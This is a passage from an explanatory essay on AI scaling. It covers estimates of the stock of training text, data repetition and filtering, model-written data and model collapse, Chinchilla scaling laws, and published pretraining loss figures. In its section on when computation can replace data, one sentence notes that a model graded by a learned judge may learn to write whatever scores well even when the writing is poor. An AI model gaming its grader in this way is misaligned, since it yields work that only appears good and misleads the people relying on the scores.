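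$$\frac{250 \times 10^9 \times 7000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}$$

Their simulation varies each figure and gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that only 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough to use, then raised the total because a model can train on the same text several times. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

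The largest known training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues also projected the demand for data from the compute used in training. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so a training run of $C$ FLOP needs $\sqrt{20C/6}$ tokens. Combining the two projections, they expected models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

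That date still looks about right. If all of Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP had gone into pretraining, the rule would have required 41 trillion tokens. Fivefold yearly growth in compute multiplies the data needed by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, each year, so it would reach 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2028.

Developers would run out of text sooner if they overtrained their models, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 5-fold overtraining would use up the stock by 2027 and 100-fold overtraining by 2025. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times. If so, some developers may already have reached the limit.

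The first forecast, made in 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The revised date is four years later because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, and that repetition does less harm than they had thought. Such a large change within two years is a reason for some doubt about the forecast, but nobody had found a new source of text.

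There are signs in 2026 that data is becoming scarce. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (TMTPost, 2026), a Chinese trade report on AI companies buying up used books, describes single orders of 1,000 to a million copies. The shortage is worse in some languages than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content and that Beijing has a 2028 plan for national AI datasets.

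Progress would continue for a while after the text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding parameters without adding data could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, but it isn't clear what they would write about, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

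Images and video would not extend the supply of data for long. Villalobos and colleagues count one image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens, which puts the web's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed web makes the stock about four times as large, but demand growing 2.4-fold a year would also quadruple in less than two years. Some scientific fields, such as genomics, produce far more data, but nobody has shown that training on DNA sequences makes a model much better at tasks that don't involve DNA.

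### Repeating and filtering text

A cheaper option is to reuse text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fall quickly. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), for example, describes models trained on four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens.

With too many passes, a model starts to overfit, which means that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues studied this by giving their models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they could use. Under the usual recipe, more passes and more parameters both made the loss fall and then rise again. The rise stopped when they strengthened weight decay, a pull on every parameter towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual level. The loss then followed

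$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula a model with 1.4 billion parameters has a loss of about 3.47, and an infinitely large one would have a loss of 3.43. So with a fixed amount of data and a fixed method, even infinite compute runs into a floor.

A better method can lower the floor. Kim and colleagues lowered it to 3.34 by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, and then to 3.27 with further tuning. Their best combination of methods needed 5.17 times less data than the usual recipe to reach the same result. They expect a similar reduction with larger bodies of text, but they are extrapolating from very small ones.

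It is less clear whether developers should repeat the best text or add worse text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models trained repeatedly on a small, information-dense German collection still outperformed a model trained on fresh but unselected German text, even after well over four passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that for models with 100 million parameters, loosening the quality filter worked better than repeating only the very best text. Both findings could be right, since the very best text may be too small a share of the data.

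*A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) describes a 2010 lecture in which Peter Norvig spoke of a "data threshold" beyond which performance stops improving. Norvig, one of the three Google researchers who made the case for very large datasets, said that in some cases performance got worse, which he attributed to the quality of the added data.

Large models seem to tolerate bad data much better than small ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1 per cent. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more eventually did best on the raw text. Larger models even gained from extra documents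 whose words were in random order. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that.

So more compute enlarges the usable supply of data, because it lets developers train models on text that they now throw away. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on their full collection of 240 trillion tokens without a filter will become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training run would reach that level in about 2030, but the model would still be learning only from what people have written.

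### Patel and Han's experiment

To estimate how much of the progress in AI has come from better data, Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered the model's design and how to train it. The texts ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models from scratch on different combinations of recipe and text, using five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

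They measured each improvement by how much compute it saved. For example, if a model needs $10^{19}$ FLOP to reach some score when trained on the 2019 text, but only $8.3 \times 10^{17}$ when trained on the 2025 text, the newer text reduces the compute needed by a factor of 12. At the largest budget, they found that six years of better data reduced it by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of better models.

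Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, once each. The sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so they concluded that the two improvements are mostly independent. If the savings in compute were independent, they should multiply to about 44-fold, but going from the 2019 model and text to those of 2025 saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The benefits therefore seem to overlap more than Patel and Han concluded from the scores, although noise may explain some of the difference.

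The main caveat is that the experiment's largest compute budget was 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Patel and Han point out that filtering matters most to small models, which have little capacity to spare, and the results of Mohri and colleagues support them. Model improvements, however, may matter most in large training runs, many of which would break down or run out of memory without them. The gap between 12.0 and 3.7 might therefore shrink or disappear at the frontier. Their combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is also about half the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues use for algorithmic progress, perhaps also because the experiment was so small.

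Even if its results are accepted, the experiment gives little support to the growth premise. Most of the texts were different selections from the same Common Crawl, which Patel and Han call "consumption of a finite stock". Choosing better pages can help a great deal, but nobody can keep finding better ones in the same collection for ever. Patel and Han did not test text written by models, and they say that pretraining progress could stall if such text adds little.

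### Text written by models

By early 2024, OpenAI's language models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the number of good-quality words in all of Common Crawl. It is unclear whether a model can learn anything from this generated text.

Rewriting human text seems to work best. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models of up to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the 20-token rule calls for. A second model paraphrased this text or turned it into questions and answers, and was rewarded in training for staying faithful to the source and covering what the first model had not yet learned. The rewritten text made the original worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition did. In the larger models, it worked better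 than the same amount of fresh human text. Some of this benefit may have come from the rewriting model, which had already learned from a lot of other text, though the reward for faithfulness was meant to prevent this.

Mixing rewritten text with web text also helps. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster, and textbooks that a model generated from keywords were worse. They found no consistent benefit from using a rewriting model larger than about 8 billion parameters, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that the instructions for rewriting mattered more than the size of the model.

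#### Model collapse

Many people worry that models will deteriorate as the web fills with their own output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. A model first loses the rare cases, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a certain surname and a model generates 1,000 names in exactly the right proportions. The chance that the surname doesn't appear is 37 per cent ($0.999^{1000}$). If it is missing and the next model learns only from those 1,000 names, that model will never produce the surname, and neither will any later model trained in the same way.

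Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model of 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, trained the next model on those continuations, and so on. The models got worse and began to produce text that the first model would never have produced. When each new model was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the damage was minor.

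The main reply is that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) studies what happens when new text piles up beside the old instead of replacing it. In a simple case, each model fits a line to the data and adds a batch of its own noisy points, equal in size to the original. The $n$th batch is only $1/n$ of the total, so its noise moves the line $1/n$ as far and adds $1/n^2$ to the average squared error. The total stays below

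$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first model, however many generations follow. If each batch replaced the last, every generation would add a full 1 and the error would grow without limit.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, which explains some of the disagreement. They expect no catastrophe as long as the training data still include human text, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases, which could be serious for someone with an unusual disease or dialect. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some kinds of model can collapse severely even when the old data are kept. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, which would count against unlimited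 growth even if the model never got worse.

Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from rewritten text at the scales they studied, but mixtures with invented textbooks showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. They tested only one generation. On this evidence, careful developers can probably avoid a disaster. It is harder to overcome the fact that rewriting adds no new facts about the world. For example, one of Yu and Xiong's source texts says that the Delphi method (a way of pooling expert opinion) came from American military work in the 1950s and 1960s. A model can turn this into any number of questions and answers, but they won't include what the work cost.

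### When computation can replace data

Some facts do not need to be in the data because they follow from other facts. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine who would win from every position if both sides played perfectly, although nobody has written most of those answers down. Enough computation can work out some of them.

AlphaZero did this by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Before each move it searched ahead, which usually led to a better choice than its neural network's initial suggestion. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the results of the search and its predictions of the winner came closer to the actual outcome. The improved network then played the next games. AlphaZero always had a suitable opponent, because its opponent improved as fast as it did.

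The same approach works in formal mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. A model attempts a problem many times, the checker rejects the failures, and the model trains on the proofs that remain. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will yield about ten correct proofs. This turns compute into data that no person had to write. But if it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, it will probably learn nothing, so developers also need easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

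The mathematical results of 2026 are a good test of the claim that models only recombine what people gave them. Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier. Both questions had been open, so the proofs cannot have been in the training data.

These proofs recombine known symbols, axioms and techniques, as does every proof by a person, so in this sense the claim is correct but sets no limit. AlphaZero is an even clearer counterexample to the stronger version of the claim, because it had no human games to recombine. However, the mathematical systems did learn from a large human literature, and their success doesn't show that they could have succeeded without it.

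All these successes depend on quick and reliable checking. If checking a proof takes ten seconds, a thousand processors can check about three billion in a year. A trial of a new variety of wheat takes a growing season, however many computers are available. Computer programs fall in between, since a machine can confirm that a program passes its tests but not that the tests cover what the customer wanted.

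In other fields, people have to judge the output, which is slow, and they are easily misled. A developer can train a second model to imitate the judges and use it to grade millions of the first model's essays. The first model may then learn to write whatever gets high grades, even if the writing isn't good. Villalobos and colleagues consider model-written data one of the most promising ways round the data shortage, but they say it is unclear whether the success in mathematics, programming and games will carry over to fields where checking is harder.

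Systems can also gather data by acting, for example by using software, running experiments or controlling robots. Genewein and colleagues think that such experience, both simulated and real, may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly. Its great advantage is that it contains new facts, and acting lets a system find out what causes what, which is often hard to learn by watching. Villalobos and colleagues think that models will probably need this experience to surpass human knowledge of the real world. Simulated experience can grow as fast as compute, but it is only as accurate as the simulator. Real-world experience is limited by the supply of laboratories, machines and willing users, which takes longer than seven months to double.

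### What a child hears

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than large language models are trained on. Estimates vary a lot, but a child probably hears between 2 and 10 million words a year, or at most about 100 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That is about 120,000 times what a child hears in ten years at the high estimate.

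The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a child also sees, touches and tries things out, and is born with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. If vision counts as 30 tokens a second, ten years of twelve-hour days add about 4.7 billion tokens, which reduces the gap to a factor of roughly 3,000. The figure of 30 is rather arbitrary, and a more detailed encoding would narrow the gap further. Models also learn much more than children do, including specialist subjects such as contract law and how to explain them in many languages.

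Still, a gap this large suggests that present methods have poor sample efficiency, meaning they learn little from each piece of data. The fivefold savings of Kim and colleagues and of Yu and Xiong are small compared with this gap. Since human brains learn from so little text, much better methods may well be possible, though some of the difference must be due to evolution and the child's other senses.

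Better sample efficiency would do more to relieve the shortage than any new source of text. If models learned a hundred times as much from each token, the public stock would be equivalent to 30,000 trillion of today's tokens. If demand kept growing at its present rate, this would delay the shortage by only about five years. But a machine that learned so efficiently might need far less data, as people do.

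## How prediction error falls with more data and computation

The conversion premise depends partly on whether more data and compute keep lowering a model's loss. Researchers have measured this more carefully than almost anything else in the argument. They train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it.

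### The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies

The scaling law that first shaped the industry came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of whom, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the parameters cut it by the same proportion, about 5 per cent, provided there was enough text. Changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

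With a fixed computing budget, a developer can double the size of a model only by halving the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. They wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data", and developers acted on it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while the later MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion.

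Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and they estimated the best size in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss that any of them reached for each amount of compute.
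- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. A small model has too little capacity and a large one sees too little text, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to all the results.

All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and the first two gave a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla using the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher, and the gain came almost entirely from dividing the same compute differently between parameters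 and tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's error to the learning rate, which sets how far training changes the parameters at each step. They thought the study had not reduced it at the right pace for shorter runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by reproducing the older result and then correcting one thing at a time. On one collection of web text, they started with an exponent of 0.84. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up, the early period of small changes, lowered it to 0.60. Correcting the pace at which the learning rate fell, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each size of model brought it to 0.50.

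Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a similar cause. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up much of a small model but very little of a large one. Their count therefore grew faster than the whole model, which made size look more important than it was. When Pearce and Song counted parameters the same way in simulated small models that obeyed the Chinchilla formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

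Both studies are now outdated as guides to training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who also care about running costs train their models on more tokens per parameter than that. But the episode is still a useful warning, because the 2020 trends were smooth over several orders of magnitude and still led developers to waste a lot of compute.

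### The loss formula

The formula from the Chinchilla study is still the usual starting point:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. $A$ sets how large this term is, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
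- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and $B$ and $\beta$ play the same roles.

Some loss is irreducible because nobody can be sure which word follows text such as "My sister's name is". Hoffmann and colleagues published the values $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. If the irreducible loss $E$ is 1.69, even a perfect predictor would be as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among $e^{1.69}$, or about 5.4, equally likely tokens.

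For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94$$

A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, takes a hundred times the compute and has a loss of about 1.81. The next table continues this pattern, and its last column uses a later estimate of the constants.

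| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{29}$ | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

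The later constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit gives $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. The 2022 fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version worse.

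The 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which removes the inconsistency. They also raise the lowest possible loss, and this matters more for the conversion premise. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the minimum under the old constants, but only 0.16 above it under the new ones. The old formula's prediction of 1.81 for the second row is slightly below the new minimum.

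### What the formula implies about limits

If a developer always splits compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks as a power of compute:

$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is about 0.15 with the 2022 constants and 0.18 with the 2024 constants. Halving the gap therefore takes about 90 times as much compute by the first estimate and 50 times by the second. The next halving multiplies compute by the same factor but reduces the loss by only half as much. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, each halving takes between two and three years.

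In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) offers an explanation for why progress has stayed affordable despite diminishing returns. The compute in these laws is an abstract amount of work, Lu argues, and the practical burden also depends on how efficiently developers do that work. Better chips and algorithms can therefore offset some of the diminishing returns, but they do not change the shape of the curve.

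Loss follows the capped curve described at the start, in which every addition of resources helps but the total improvement never passes a fixed level. The same numbers also fit Altman's logarithm if we measure progress by how many times the remaining gap to that level has halved. That count rises by one each time compute grows 50-fold or 90-fold, and it can keep rising without limit. Whether the formula implies a ceiling on intelligence therefore depends on how intelligence relates to loss.

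Kaplan and colleagues give a reason to take the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss more seriously than the loss itself. If someone added a string of random tokens to every text, the average loss would rise because no model can predict random tokens, but the models would be just as able as before. Only the gap would be meaningful in that case, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that even a small decrease in it could bring a significant improvement in quality.

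Loss is an average over all tokens, and very few of them require hard reasoning. For example, the last token of a 2,000-token medical case report might be the diagnosis. A model that has narrowed it down to ten equally likely diseases has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, on that token, while one that can work out the answer has a loss of almost zero. Averaged over the whole report, the difference is about 0.001 per token. Chinchilla's gap is 0.25 per token, or about 500 over the same report. Learning to make the diagnosis would therefore close less than half a per cent of the gap, and a model could close most of it without learning to diagnose anything.

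A lower limit on loss therefore need not limit how useful a model can become. But the last reductions in loss before that limit might come mostly from better predictions of rare surnames and the habits of individual writers, and the formula doesn't distinguish these from medical knowledge.

Scores on any test have to level off, since nobody can get more than 100 per cent. Shukla (2025) overlooks this in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. He converts the Chinchilla curve into scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, finds that they level off near 95 per cent, and concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. He also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula it is the exponent for parameters.

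### Why loss follows a power law

An explanation of the power law would help to show whether it will continue. Kaplan and colleagues mention one possible explanation from geometry. Suppose we estimate the temperature at each point from the nearest thermometer. Halving the typical distance to a thermometer takes twice as many thermometers along a road, four times as many across a field, and eight times as many throughout a building. With $d$ dimensions it takes $2^d$ times as many, so the error falls roughly as $D^{-1/d}$, where $D$ is the number of measurements. The exponent would then be very roughly one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.095 for data, which would mean about ten features. That seems very few for all of written language, so the idea is at best incomplete.

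Another explanation is based on how often words and pieces of knowledge occur. By Zipf's law, the most common word in a language is about twice as frequent as the second most common and three times as frequent as the third. Useful pieces of knowledge may follow a similar pattern, and a model may learn the most common ones first. If the $k$th piece is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.3}$, then after a model has learned $n$ pieces, the remaining error is proportional to $n^{-0.3}$. Learning ten times as many pieces roughly halves the remaining error. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) sets out the assumptions needed to derive a scaling law from word frequencies, but does not explain why language has these patterns.

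The most precise account is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. It concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Words influence later words, but the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta'}$. Chance produces false correlations too, and with $D$ training tokens these have a size of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. A model can learn only correlations that stand out from this noise, so its useful range is

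$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta')}$$

Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains above the floor falls as $n^{-\gamma'}$. Putting the two together gives

$$L - E \propto D^{-\gamma'/(2\beta')}$$

For example, if $\beta'$ were 1 and $\gamma'$ were 0.3, four times as much text would double the useful range and bring the loss about 19 per cent closer to the floor. (The primes distinguish these exponents from the ones in the earlier formulas.)

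Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents and used them to predict how fast loss should fall, with no adjustable parameters. Their predictions closely matched the results from models they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is impressive because earlier theories could not predict the exponent for a real language model. But both collections of text are small, and the theory covers only models limited by data. It also assumes that a model quickly learns nearly everything within its useful range, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for simpler kinds of model.

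Not everyone thinks the pattern comes from language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws even in models trained on random walks through networks, where the data contain no obvious power law. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, looks for a cause in the model itself. A model has to represent many more features than it can keep separate, so they interfere with one another, and part of the resulting loss halves when the model's width doubles. The accounts are partly compatible, since the formula has separate terms for data and model size.

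If the exponent for data does come from the text, a different choice of text might change it. Cagnetta and colleagues mention earlier work in which careful selection of data beat the power law, both in theory and in practice, so the present rate of diminishing returns is not necessarily permanent. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined how removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting change the way loss scales, using more than 2,000 models.

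### When data run short

If a shortage of text stops $D$ from growing, the lowest loss the Chinchilla formula allows is $E + B/D^{\beta}$ instead of $E$, however large the model becomes. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and the 2022 constants, an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85, only 0.08 lower than Chinchilla's.

With the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the effective stock of public text, this second floor is 1.73 by the 2022 constants and 1.83 by those of 2024. Each is within 0.04 of the irreducible loss given by the same constants, so running out of public text would prevent surprisingly little further reduction in average loss. The effect on ability depends on what a model would learn by closing that remaining gap, which probably includes facts that appear only once or twice in the whole stock.

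The formula also treats every token as new. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one pass through their data, but the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some repetition. According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula to repeated text. They found that extra compute is eventually better used for more parameters than for more passes through the data.

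The floor of 3.43 that Kim and colleagues found with 200 million tokens is a rough check on the Chinchilla formula, which gives 3.64 for that amount of text with the 2022 constants and 3.73 with the 2024 ones. The agreement is closer than one might expect, given that the texts and methods were different. Their models may have done somewhat better because they were trained on the same text repeatedly.

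### Extrapolating the curve

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) devotes a section to how tricky it is to fit the formula in practice. For example, for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which is within the range of the original experiments, the 2024 Chinchilla constants and the unrounded 2022 constants both predict a loss of 2.53, with a difference of less than 0.001. Yet their floors are 0.12 apart, about half the gap that the 2022 constants gave for Chinchilla. Measurements on small models can therefore agree with a formula almost perfectly and still leave its floor uncertain.

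Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term to scaling laws. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas inside and far outside the range of models used to fit them. In one test, the Chinchilla formula's error was about four times as large far outside the range as inside it. A newer formula did much better. One variant of the newer formula was more accurate than the plain version inside the range, but its error far outside was almost four times as large, so a formula that fits the data more closely does not always predict better.

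The fit also depends on the choice of training runs. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, $N$ and $D$ rise together, and their effects on the loss are hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with a single ratio and tested them on runs with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's formula only 50 per cent. This is a practical problem because developers now use much more than 20 tokens per parameter.

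Hoffmann and colleagues also found some evidence that the curve isn't quite a power law. Their results bent slightly, so projections from the smallest models differed from projections from the largest. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the study's main conclusions hold even after fairly large changes to the underlying data. The advice to increase parameters and tokens together is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of the error floor.

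Kaplan and colleagues recognised that their trends could not continue for ever. Their law for compute implied that loss would eventually approach zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. They calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around $10^{12}$ parameters and $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, with a loss of about 1.7. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Grok 4's training run used several hundred times that much compute, and models have kept improving at mathematics, programming and many other tasks. The conjecture may still have been roughly right about the lowest possible loss, since 1.7 is close to later estimates, though these come from different text.

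The scaling formula describes a pattern observed over a tested range, and no proof shows that it holds beyond that range. The largest budget in the second Chinchilla experiment was $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Grok 4 used. The formula's constants are also specific to one body of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, and *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) cautions that clear laws hold only for loss on a fixed distribution of data. Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Engineers use that law routinely, but it fails when a gas becomes cold and dense enough to turn into a liquid.

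## Whether lower prediction error means more intelligence

More compute has lowered loss over the range that researchers have tested. The conversion premise also requires lower loss to bring more intelligence, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that it does. He grants that modern AI can look like a collection of techniques for particular abilities, but he thinks these techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He therefore regards progress in prediction as key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's measurements of progress in prediction, which companies rarely share.

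People at OpenAI have thought this way for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes quoting the team behind that model, records their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo holds all of a company's code in one place. OpenAI has never published its code, so its models are unlikely to have memorised it.

### The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, counting only what each model had learned in pretraining. He calls the loss $L$ log-perplexity because perplexity is $e^L$, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and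 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the unreleased model.

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 per token, 0.143 more than Astra's. For a typical file of 1,000 tokens, Astra therefore gives the actual text a probability $e^{143}$, or about $10^{62}$, times as high as GPT-4o does.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

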